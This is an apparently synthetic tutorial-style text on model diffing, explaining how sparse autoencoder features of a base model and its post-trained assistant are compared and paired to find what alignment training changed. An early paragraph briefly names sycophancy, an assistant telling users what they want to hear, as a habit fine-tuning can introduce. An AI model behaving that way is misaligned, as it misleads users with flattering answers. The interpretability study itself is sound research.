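# Matching features between a base model and its post-trained version to find what alignment training changed

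## What is compared: a base model, its post-trained version and their features

Model diffing is the study of how training changes the internals of a neural network. For language models, it usually means comparing a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with the assistant that developers make by training it further. One way is to extract a long list of features from each model and pair them by similarity. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that represents something, such as a topic or a refusal. If a feature of the assistant has no match in the base model, the further training may have added it. Neuroscientists use some of the same methods to match components of different people's brain scans.

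Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning takes far less computation than the training before it, so its effects should be limited in scope and easier to understand than a whole model. Fine-tuning is also worth studying because some unwanted habits appear at this stage, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

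### From base model to assistant

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes such models as treating an instruction as a passage to continue, so a question may produce more questions of the same kind instead of an answer.

Post-training, also called alignment training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model in the open Olmo 3 family spent about 47 days in base training, most of them on 5.5 trillion tokens of text, and about 9 days in post-training. The developers released checkpoints from every stage, so outsiders can compare the model before and after each one.

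Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the weights so that the model gives those responses a higher probability. Preference training comes next, often by direct preference optimization (DPO). As *WildTrace* (2026) sets out, each DPO example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own responses and a reward function scores them. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, $q$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response, the usual objective is

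$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(q,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second penalizes drift from a fixed reference model, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty; some recipes drop this term. The reward may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) summarizes supervised fine-tuning as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and reinforcement learning against a checking program as teaching judgment.

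These stages change very different proportions of the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints weight by weight. They found that reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected to the fixed tolerance used in these counts, because the gap between neighbouring values in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format common in training, grows with the size of the number. Their recount found a milder contrast, with 36–92% of the weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

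The explanations for sparse updates differ between DPO and reinforcement learning. A DPO update is the gradient for the preferred response minus the gradient for the rejected one, so much of what the two responses share cancels. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that more than 90% of the entries in this difference were close to zero, against 4–20% for the corresponding SFT gradient. In reinforcement learning, rounding is a large part of the explanation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but that bfloat16 loses any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.01 has to change by about 0.00004 to register, and at the usual learning rates a single step changes it by only about 0.000003.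 When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, though they maintain that rounding alone cannot explain the sparsity and that the updates also favour particular regions of the weight matrices.

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to what the model now represents, so one has to look at its activations to see what training did to its concepts. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning updates were spread across nearly all the weight matrices and were close to full rank, so they can affect almost every direction on which those matrices act. A small edit in an early layer also changes the input to all the later ones.

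### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector for each token, called the activation, $x \in \mathbb{R}^n$. In Llama 3 8B, $n$ is 4,096. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that features correspond to directions in this space. For instance, there might be a direction $d$ for refusal, and the activation would contain a large multiple of $d$ when the model is about to refuse a request. Only $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, but networks seem to represent many more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition.

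Superposition makes the directions hard to find, since any one activation is a sum of unknown parts. The standard tool for taking it apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its equations are

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j .$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into $m$ numbers, almost all of them zero. Each number belongs to one latent, the basic unit of the SAE. Row $j$ of $W$ is the encoder direction of latent $j$, which determines when the latent fires. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation. Column $j$ of $D$ is the decoder direction $d_j$, and a latent that fires with strength $z_j$ adds $z_j d_j$ to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. The full set of decoder directions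 is called the dictionary, and it contains many more directions than the activation has dimensions. For example, an SAE trained on Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) had 131,000 latents, about 32 for every dimension.

The function $\sigma$ and the training loss together keep $z$ sparse. In the older design $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss has two terms:

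$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

The first term, the reconstruction error, stops the SAE from producing neat labels unrelated to the activation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages the use of many small coefficients on every token. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes the TopK design as the most popular at present. In this design, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so sparsity is automatic and the loss needs only the reconstruction error.

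Neither loss depends on meaning, so a latent need not match a concept that the model uses. For this reason, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for the learned encoder-decoder pair and "feature" for the property of the model that the pair may capture. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and sometimes a bad one. For example, if apologies and refusals always occurred together in the training text, training for reconstruction could not separate them, and one latent might well stand for both.

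### Independent component analysis

Signal processing had a version of this problem long before language models. Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from recordings that mix several sources and tries to recover the sources. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, uses the example of a room with music, a voice and two microphones. Sound adds linearly, so each microphone records a weighted sum of the two sources, with weights that depend on its distance from each:

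$$x = As, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} a_1 & b_1 \\ a_2 & b_2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $s$ holds the amplitudes of the music and the voice at one moment, $x$ holds the two recordings at that moment, and the first column of $A$ gives the strength with which the music reaches each microphone. Placing many moments as columns gives the usual form $X = AS$.

The analyst knows only $X$, but assuming that the sources are statistically independent makes a solution possible. ICA searches for an unmixing matrix, an estimate of $A^{-1}$, whose outputs depend on one another as little as possible. ICA fails when the sources are Gaussian. Forré (2026) shows in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that independent Gaussian sources of equal variance keep the same distribution under any rotation, so the true rotation cannot be recovered from the recordings.

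ICA and SAEs both treat an observed vector as a fixed matrix times a vector of hidden amounts, and in both cases the researcher wants to find the columns of that matrix. Basic ICA assumes as many sources as microphones and relies on the sources being independent, whereas an SAE has far more latents than dimensions and relies on sparsity.

### Why the numbering is arbitrary

The two methods also share an awkward property, which numbers make easy to see. Let

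$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad s = \begin{bmatrix} 4 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix},$$

so that the music has amplitude 4 and the voice −1. The microphones record $2\cdot4 + 1\cdot(-1) = 7$ and $1\cdot4 + 3\cdot(-1) = 1$. Now list the voice first with its sign flipped, list the music second at double size, and adjust the columns to compensate:

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -3 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad s' = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 8 \end{bmatrix}.$$

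The recordings are again 7 and 1. Forré writes the general case in one line (with an added offset, omitted here). For any permutation matrix $P$ and any invertible diagonal matrix $\Lambda$,

$$As = (AP\Lambda)(\Lambda^{-1}P^{-1}s).$$

The sources on the right-hand side are also independent, so both versions fit the data equally well, and the data don't determine the sources' order, sign or scale. Analysts usually fix the scale by giving every source a variance of 1, but the order and sign remain undetermined. The same problem occurs in brain imaging. Wein, Tomé and colleagues (2020) note in *A Constrained ICA-EMD Model for Group Level fMRI Analysis* that ICA returns different people's components in different orders.

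For an SAE the argument is just as short. Paulo and Belrose shuffle the rows of the encoder and apply the matching shuffle to the columns of the decoder. In symbols, replace $W$ by $PW$, $c$ by $Pc$ and $D$ by $DP^{\top}$. The latent activations become $Pz$, the same numbers in a new order, and the reconstruction is

$$DP^{\top}Pz + b = Dz + b = \hat{x}.$$

This holds for ReLU, which acts on each entry separately, and for TopK, because reordering the entries doesn't change which $k$ values are largest. The shuffled SAE has the same latents and computes the same function, although its weight matrices may look very different from the originals.

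Scale is less of a problem, because SAEs are usually trained with every decoder direction held at length 1. Without that constraint, one could double an encoder row and its offset in a ReLU SAE and halve the matching decoder column without changing the output. Sign is normally fixed as well, because ReLU and TopK SAEs use only non-negative activations. Nelson and colleagues, who favour a rule that permits negative activations, count both sign and order as trivial freedoms.

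Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a base model and another on its post-trained version, each from its own random initialization. Latent 512 may fire on French legal text in the first SAE and on lines of Python in the second. A latent's number reflects only its arbitrary position when training began, so comparing the two dictionaries row by row would show large differences even if alignment training had changed nothing.

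Neurons keep their positions during post-training, which edits the base model's weights in place without reordering the neurons. Neuron 512 in a given layer of the post-trained model therefore comes from neuron 512 in the same layer of the base model. Mukherjee and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues rely on this when they count changed weights, because they subtract one model's weight from the other's at each position. Zhu and colleagues also found that separate training runs changed many of the same weights. They took five reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, and measured the overlap between the sets of weights that each pair of runs had changed. In the layer they report, the overlap was 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47 for the same number of weights changed at random.

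Neurons are easy to match between the two models because they keep the same numbering, but a single neuron may respond in several unrelated contexts (polysemanticity), which makes a change in its behaviour hard to interpret. SAE features are meant to avoid this problem, but they do not share a numbering across the models. Their directions can still be compared, because the post-trained model inherits the base model's layers and so its activation vectors use the same coordinates. Two language models trained separately from scratch would not share coordinates in this way.

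### When a latent has no partner

Latents can't be matched by number, so the researcher has to match them by their properties. For each latent of the post-trained model, the researcher looks for a sufficiently similar latent in the base model's dictionary. If the search finds none, the latent is an orphan, and the method's central question is whether alignment training created it.

An orphan, a latent with no match in the base model's SAE, is not necessarily a new feature. The base model may have the feature while its SAE missed it or split it among several latents (even two SAEs trained on the same model disagree to some extent). New behaviour also doesn't require a new feature. Minder and colleagues report that earlier studies suspected, without conclusive evidence, that fine-tuning mostly shifts and repurposes abilities the base model already has. *Represented but misread* (2026), which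 follows several open models through their post-training checkpoints, takes a related position in its title, that post-training changes how a model reads out what it represents.

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a latent in the assistant's dictionary fires on requests for help with a crime, just before the assistant declines. It is a plausible thing to find; Minder and colleagues identified several refusal-related latents in the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns from both models at once. The most similar latent in the base dictionary fires on people saying no in novels and letters. To measure the similarity, take the cosine of the angle between the two decoder directions,

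$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\|d\|\,\|d'\|},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here it comes to 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees. Chance would hardly produce that, since two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Yet the two directions are far from identical. Perhaps post-training took the base model's notion of a person declining and bent it towards the assistant's own refusals, or perhaps it built something new that overlaps with the old notion.

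The matching procedure has no category for such cases. It uses a threshold, $\tau$, below which a pair does not count as the same feature. Paulo and Belrose use 0.7, which leaves the refusal latent an orphan, with no partner, so it counts as new. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.6 gives it a partner and makes it count as old, even though both models and both dictionaries are unchanged.

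## How two features are compared and paired

The cosine of 0.62 in the refusal example was measured between the two latents' decoder directions. Comparing the text on which the latents fire, or their effects on the model's output, would give different scores, possibly on the other side of the threshold. A pairing rule then uses the scores across all candidate pairs to decide which latents are partners, so the choice of rule also affects which latents are left as orphans.

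### Measures that use only the weights

Decoder cosine is the usual starting point. With decoder directions at length 1, the cosine is simply an inner product,

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k ,$$

where $j$ is a latent in one dictionary and $k$ a latent in the other. A researcher can compute it without running either model. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used it to trace latents from layer to layer in Gemma 2 2B. They tested the links by intervention, removing the earlier latent with the highest cosine and checking whether the later one stopped firing. Success fell sharply when they removed a random choice from the five closest latents instead, so the ranking by cosine does carry information about which latents belong together.

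Encoder cosine, $w_j \cdot w_k / (\|w_j\|\,\|w_k\|)$, makes the same comparison between encoder rows. It has worked worse in practice than decoder cosine, even though the encoder rows determine when a latent fires. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2025), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents between layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 and measured how often the paired latents fired together. Pairs matched on encoder weights alone did poorly, while pairs matched on decoder weights alone did about as well as pairs matched on both. This is probably because an encoder row has to distinguish its feature from overlapping features, so the row depends on what else the dictionary contains.

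The two cosines can also check each other. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder comparisons, run separately, give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared its own SAE with one from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Most latents with a high decoder similarity also had a high encoder similarity, but for a smaller group the two comparisons gave different partners. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that such disagreements disappear in the limit of unlimited data. The proof assumes that every training run approaches the same well-separated set of features, a large assumption given how much real dictionaries differ.

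Both cosines assume a shared coordinate system. If someone rotated all of a model's activations at one layer and undid the rotation immediately afterwards, the model would behave exactly as before. But an SAE trained on the rotated activations would have decoder directions pointing elsewhere, and their cosines with the old ones would be meaningless. The cosine can't be computed at all when the two vectors have different numbers of entries. Laptev and colleagues could not apply their method to Gemma Scope's attention SAEs for this reason, since those vectors have 2,048 entries and the vectors in the rest of the layer have 2,304.

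A fine-tuned model largely inherits its base model's coordinates, and work on pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, suggests that this inheritance is robust. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied a public SAE for Gemma 3 1B to pruned copies of the model. The SAE left 1.1% of the variance in the original model's activations unexplained. With half of the weights removed, it left 2.4% unexplained under a careful pruning method (Wanda) and 7.7% under a cruder one. The old directions still described the activations even though Wanda had ruined the model's ability to predict text, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 64 to about 34,000. The result was weaker for Gemma 2 2B, where unexplained variance rose from 26.7% to 37.3% under Wanda, so how well the coordinates hold up needs to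 be checked for each pair of models.

### Folded parameters

Cosine ignores length, and therefore ignores how strongly a latent has to fire. Balagansky and colleagues wanted to keep this information, and their method, SAE Match, puts it back into the weights. The Gemma Scope SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold $t_j$ and otherwise outputs zero. SAE Match divides latent $j$'s encoder row and offset by this threshold and multiplies its decoder column by it:

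$$\tilde w_j = \frac{w_j}{t_j}, \qquad \tilde c_j = \frac{c_j}{t_j}, \qquad \tilde d_j = t_j d_j, \qquad \tilde t_j = 1 .$$

The SAE's output stays the same, because the latent's activation shrinks by exactly the factor by which its decoder column grows. After this folding, the method compares latents by squared distance. For the decoder part, with $d_j$ and $d_k$ at length 1,

$$\|\tilde d_j - \tilde d_k\|^2 = t_j^2 + t_k^2 - 2\,t_j t_k \,(d_j \cdot d_k).$$

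Suppose a latent with threshold 1 has two candidate partners. The first has cosine 0.95 and threshold 3, giving a distance of $1 + 9 - 5.7 = 4.3$. The second has cosine 0.6 and threshold 1, giving $1 + 1 - 1.2 = 0.8$. With folding, the second candidate is closer even though its direction is less similar. In a complete one-to-one pairing, the sum of the squared thresholds is the same however the latents are paired, so minimizing the total decoder distance is equivalent to maximizing the sum of $t_j t_k (d_j \cdot d_k)$, which gives more weight to latents with high thresholds.

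The method assumes JumpReLU thresholds as well as shared coordinates. Balagansky and colleagues designed it to compare layers, where activations and thresholds grow with depth. A base model and its post-trained version probably differ less in scale at the same layer, so folding has less to correct. In the original experiments, a language model judged whether the written descriptions of paired latents meant the same thing. Folding improved the ratings, but hardly any pairs in the first ten layers were rated as the same. Paulo and Belrose report that DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so the good results in later layers probably depend in part on that choice.

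### Measures that use the models' behaviour

Another way to compare latents is to run both models on the same text and see whether the latents fire together. Let the vector $H_j$ list the activations of latent $j$ on every token of the text. Suvorikova and colleagues use what amounts to the cosine between two such lists:

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{H_j \cdot H_k}{\|H_j\|\,\|H_k\|} .$$

Suppose two latents have activations $(0,2,0,1,0)$ and $(0,4,0,2,0)$ on five tokens. Their cosine similarity is exactly 1, because they fire on the same tokens in the same proportions. If the second latent also fires with strength 3 on the last token, the similarity falls to $10/\sqrt{5 \cdot 29} \approx 0.83$. The ordinary correlation coefficient subtracts each latent's mean first, which makes little difference for a latent that is zero on almost every token.

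Suvorikova and colleagues define this measure for two SAEs of one model, but it also applies to two models if each SAE encodes the activations of its own model. It does not require common coordinates, but both models must split the text into the same tokens, and there must be enough text for rare latents to fire. The kind of text also matters. A latent for refusing criminal requests would scarcely fire on ordinary web pages, so a few accidental activations could determine its score. In a very small model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the average mismatch between the same five SAEs was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. The difference was not consistent in larger models, partly because opposing changes cancelled out.

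Co-activation also requires the latents to fire on the same tokens, so a latent that fires on "cannot" and one that fires on "can't" would score zero. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead compares the contexts in which latents fire. The method takes the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly, looks up the model's activations for those tokens at a common reference layer, and weights each activation by how strongly the latent fires. Each latent becomes a weighted cloud of points, and the distance between two latents is the least total movement of weight needed to turn one cloud into the other (the Wasserstein distance). Cao and colleagues developed the method because decoder directions from distant layers describe different spaces. It would also work for two models, with the base model's activations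 as the common reference.

The remaining measure compares effects. Let $F$ be the part of the model that turns an activation $x$ into output scores for every possible next token. On a token where latent $j$ has activation $h_j$, removing the latent changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = F(x - h_j d_j) - F(x),$$

and the causal similarity of two latents is the normalized inner product of these changes, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over tokens:

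$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,e_j \cdot e_k\,]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}} .$$

Comparing a base model with its assistant in this way requires only that the two models share a vocabulary and run on the same text, since each latent acts through its own model. The method takes a lot of compute because every latent needs its own run of the later layers on every passage.

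Suvorikova and colleagues show how causal similarity relates to the cheaper measures. Suppose that small changes in the activation affect the output linearly, through a fixed matrix $J$. Removing latent $j$ then changes the output by $-h_j J d_j$, and the similarity splits into two factors:

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j, Jd_k).$$

Causal similarity therefore cannot exceed co-activation. The second factor is the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. A component of the activation that has no influence on the output does not affect this cosine, even though it may dominate the decoder cosine. Real language models are not linear, so the formula is an approximation that improves as the removed contribution gets smaller.

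None of these scores measures how much a feature affects the model's output. Borobia and colleagues took the 100 latents of an unpruned model with the closest counterparts in the pruned model's dictionary, and the 100 with the most distant ones. They removed the latents one at a time and measured the change in the output over 64 prompts. On average, removing a poorly matched latent changed the output as much as removing a well matched one.

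### Three hard cases

Training could change when a feature appears without changing its direction. For example, the assistant might use the base model's direction for a person declining when a user asks for help with a crime. Suvorikova and colleagues construct an extreme example from a single direction that occurs with varying strength $z$. One latent fires when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when $z$ is above 2, so their decoder cosine is 1 and their co-activation is 0. Between two models, such a change can be harder to see, because the SAEs may have identical weights for the latent while the assistant produces the direction in new contexts. Every measure based on weights would then show a perfect match. That is correct for someone looking for new directions, but it misses a change that matters a great deal for behaviour.

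In the reverse case, a latent keeps its triggers while its direction rotates. Suvorikova and colleagues again give an exact construction, in which two perpendicular directions always occur together with equal strength. If one latent writes the first direction and another writes the second, their decoder cosine is 0 and their co-activation is 1. Whether they are the same feature depends on the later layers. The causal similarity is 1 if those layers respond to both directions in the same way, so that the rotation has no effect, and −1 if they respond in opposite ways.

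Finally, a feature may be split. Suppose one base latent for refusals corresponds to two latents in the assistant, one for refusals on medical topics and one for the rest, with the same decoder direction. Let $m$ be the average squared activation of the original latent, and $m_i$ the part of it that belongs to piece $i$. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the co-activation of the whole with that piece is

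$$\rho_{\text{act}} = \sqrt{m_i/m} .$$

If a feature splits into two equal pieces, each scores 0.71, just enough to match at a threshold of 0.7. Three equal pieces score 0.58 each and fail. An 80% and 20% split gives scores of 0.89 and 0.45, so the smaller piece appears new even though it was part of the original feature.

The table shows how the measures come apart. The causal column assumes a linear effect on the output, the same in both models.

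| Case | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, entirely different triggers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same triggers, perpendicular directions | 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| One latent split into two equal pieces | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Same triggers, nearly parallel directions, opposite effects | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

The last row is a case that Suvorikova and colleagues constructed to show how badly decoder cosine can mislead. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the two decoder directions be $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, rescaled to length 1. Their cosine is $0.99/1.01 \approx 0.98$, high enough to count as the same feature under any reasonable threshold. But if $u$ has no effect on the later layers, only the small $v$ parts affect the output, and those have opposite signs. One latent could then make a refusal more likely and the other less likely.

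Two dictionaries can also combine the same features differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, argue that different mixtures of shared features make two networks look less alike than they are. They analyze neurons, but the same arithmetic applies to latents that mix features. Suppose one dictionary's latents combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. With equal weights and independent features, each latent shares only one of its two features with its best match, so their correlation is only 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, every latent would be unmatched, although both dictionaries describe the same features.

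These cases suggest using more than one measure. Decoder cosine takes little enough compute to apply to all latents. Co-activation can then test the resulting pairs and look for matches for latents that seem to have none. The causal comparison takes more compute, so it is practical only for a few dozen latents that seem interesting.

### From similarities to pairs

After choosing a measure, the researcher fills in a table with one row for each base latent and one column for each assistant latent. The common pairing rules produce different pairs from the small table below, which uses invented numbers.

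| | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| $b_2$ | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $b_3$ | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule, best match, pairs each of the assistant's latents with the most similar base latent. Several latents can share a partner, so $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both paired with $b_1$, while $c_3$ is paired with $b_3$. The result also depends on the direction of the search. Searching from the base side matches both $b_1$ and $b_2$ to $c_1$, and matches no base latent to $c_2$.

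Mutual nearest-neighbour matching is stricter and keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best match. Here it pairs $b_1$ with $c_1$ and $b_3$ with $c_3$. It leaves $c_2$ unpaired because its best match, $b_1$, is closer to $c_1$.

Greedy pairing takes the largest number in the table, removes its row and column, and repeats. It pairs $b_1$ with $c_1$ at 0.90, then $b_3$ with $c_3$ at 0.40, and finally $b_2$ with $c_2$ at 0.30. The total is 1.60.

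Hungarian assignment finds the complete one-to-one pairing with the highest total. It pairs $b_1$ with $c_2$, $b_2$ with $c_1$ and $b_3$ with $c_3$, for a total of $0.85 + 0.88 + 0.40 = 2.13$. Compared with greedy pairing, the score is 0.02 lower for $c_1$ and 0.55 higher for $c_2$. Three latents on each side allow only six pairings, but the number grows too quickly to check them all for a real dictionary. The algorithm instead assigns a number to each row and column so that no table entry exceeds the sum of its row and column numbers. Here, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.40 for the rows and 0.05, 0 and 0 for the columns meet this condition. A complete pairing uses each row and column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all six numbers, which is 2.13. The pairing above reaches that bound, so no other pairing can have a higher total.

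| Rule | Pairs before the threshold | New at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best match | $c_1$–$b_1$, $c_2$–$b_1$, $c_3$–$b_3$ | $c_3$ |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | $c_1$–$b_1$, $c_3$–$b_3$ | $c_2$, $c_3$ |
| Greedy | $c_1$–$b_1$, $c_2$–$b_2$, $c_3$–$b_3$ | $c_2$, $c_3$ |
| Hungarian | $c_1$–$b_2$, $c_2$–$b_1$, $c_3$–$b_3$ | $c_3$ |

The right pairing method depends on where $c_2$ came from. If $b_1$ split into $c_1$ and $c_2$, neither is new, and best match gives the right partners. If $b_1$ became $c_1$ and training added $c_2$ as a new feature, greedy pairing is right. The similarities alone can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to look at what the latents do.

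Some relations between the rules hold for any table. A latent with an accepted partner under one of the other rules has at least one similarity above the threshold, so best match accepts it too and never produces more orphans than they do. Greedy pairing always includes the mutual nearest neighbours, because nothing larger in their row or column could have taken either latent first. Hungarian and greedy pairing have no fixed order. In the table

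$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.72 & 0.65 \\ 0.65 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

greedy pairing accepts the 0.72 and produces one orphan. The Hungarian total is highest with the two entries of 0.65, and a threshold of 0.7 then rejects both.

On real dictionaries, the choice between best match and Hungarian assignment often matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used best match and repeated the analysis with Hungarian assignment. Latents matched under both rules made up 97.8% of those matched under either. Paulo and Belrose also saw little difference. But both studies compared SAEs trained on a single unchanged model, and the two rules give different results only when several latents have the same best match. If post-training splits features, this should happen more often between a base model and its post-trained version.

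A latent with a good partner may also not be real. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data built from 512 known features. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one by cosine similarity, using Hungarian assignment, and compared each latent with the true features. Latents with closer partners tended to resemble a true feature more closely, with a correlation of 0.63. But a small cluster, about 15 latents per SAE in some runs, matched well across the two SAEs and resembled no true feature. These latents were much less likely to fire, so checking how often latents fire would help to catch them.

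### Forced pairs and unequal dictionaries

When two dictionaries are the same size, Hungarian assignment gives every latent a partner, even if the match is poor. For example, SAE Match paired a latent for grammar and linguistic structures in layer 19 with one for historical events and timelines in layer 20. The threshold is supposed to remove such pairs afterwards, but by then they have already influenced the result, because the algorithm may have broken up a good pair to improve two bad ones, as in the two-row table above.

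The researcher can fix this by adding one dummy partner for each of the assistant's latents, with a similarity equal to the threshold $\tau$, and letting real base latents go unused. The algorithm then accepts a real pair only if this improves the total. In the table of two rows, keeping the 0.72 pair and giving the other latent a dummy totals $0.72 + 0.70 = 1.42$, against 1.30 for the two pairs at 0.65, so the algorithm keeps the 0.72 pair. In the table of three rows, $c_3$ gets a dummy and the other two keep their Hungarian partners. Because the threshold now affects the pairing, the researcher has to rerun the algorithm for every value of $\tau$.

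If the two dictionaries differ in size, one-to-one matching always leaves some latents without a partner (orphans). For example, if the base dictionary has 16,384 latents and the assistant's has 32,768, at least half of the assistant's latents will be orphans. Best match doesn't have this limit, but a larger dictionary gives each latent more candidates, which raises the best similarity expected by chance. Training both dictionaries at the same size, with the same settings, avoids the problem.

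### Soft matching

When one feature has become several, it makes sense to let a latent divide itself among several partners. Laptev and colleagues mention a simple version, which keeps the $k$ closest partners instead of one. Soft matching does this with a budget. In the form that Longon and colleagues use, each of the $N_a$ latents in one dictionary has a mass of $1/N_a$ and each of the $N_b$ latents in the other has room for $1/N_b$. Let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation between latents $i$ and $j$, and $P_{ij}$ the mass that moves between them. The score is

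$$\max_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_a}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_b} .$$

For dictionaries of equal size, this reduces to the best one-to-one pairing. If two base latents have each split into two pieces, each base latent has a mass of 1/2 and each piece has room for 1/4, so each base latent's mass exactly fills its own two pieces.

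The budget fits less well when only one latent has split. With three base latents and four in the assistant, the split latent has a mass of 1/3 while its two pieces need 1/2 between them. The missing 1/6 has to come from unrelated latents. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by weighting each latent by its energy, the average of its squared activation, as a share of the dictionary's total. The energies of the pieces add up to the energy of the original, so the masses agree however uneven the split. Their method then minimizes

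$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P \,\|\, a \otimes b\big), \qquad c_{jk} = 2\big(1-\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the energy shares, which fix the row and column sums of $P$. The second term, with strength $\varepsilon$, spreads the mass more evenly and makes the problem quick to solve.

The output is a set of fractions. In the small children's-story model, for example, a latent from one SAE and a latent from another both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". 98.75% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. The first looks like part of a broader latent in the other dictionary, and one-to-one pairing would reduce this relation to either a match or a failure.

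Soft matching still needs a threshold. It must assign all of a latent's mass, so a latent that is really new sends its mass to poor partners, just as in a forced pair. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore report the fraction of a latent's mass that goes to partners above a chosen similarity, and a fraction near zero marks an orphan. Dividing the mass also doesn't raise the similarities. The 20% piece in the earlier example still has a co-activation of 0.45 with the original latent, which is below 0.7.

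Weighting by energy can obscure rare features, because a latent that seldom fires contributes little to the overall score. Across three models and two dictionary sizes, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the weakest latents, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the total mismatch. The strongest latents, which held 50% of the energy, accounted for 16–29%. When studying refusals, it is useful to check the fractions for individual latents as well as the total.

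### Cost

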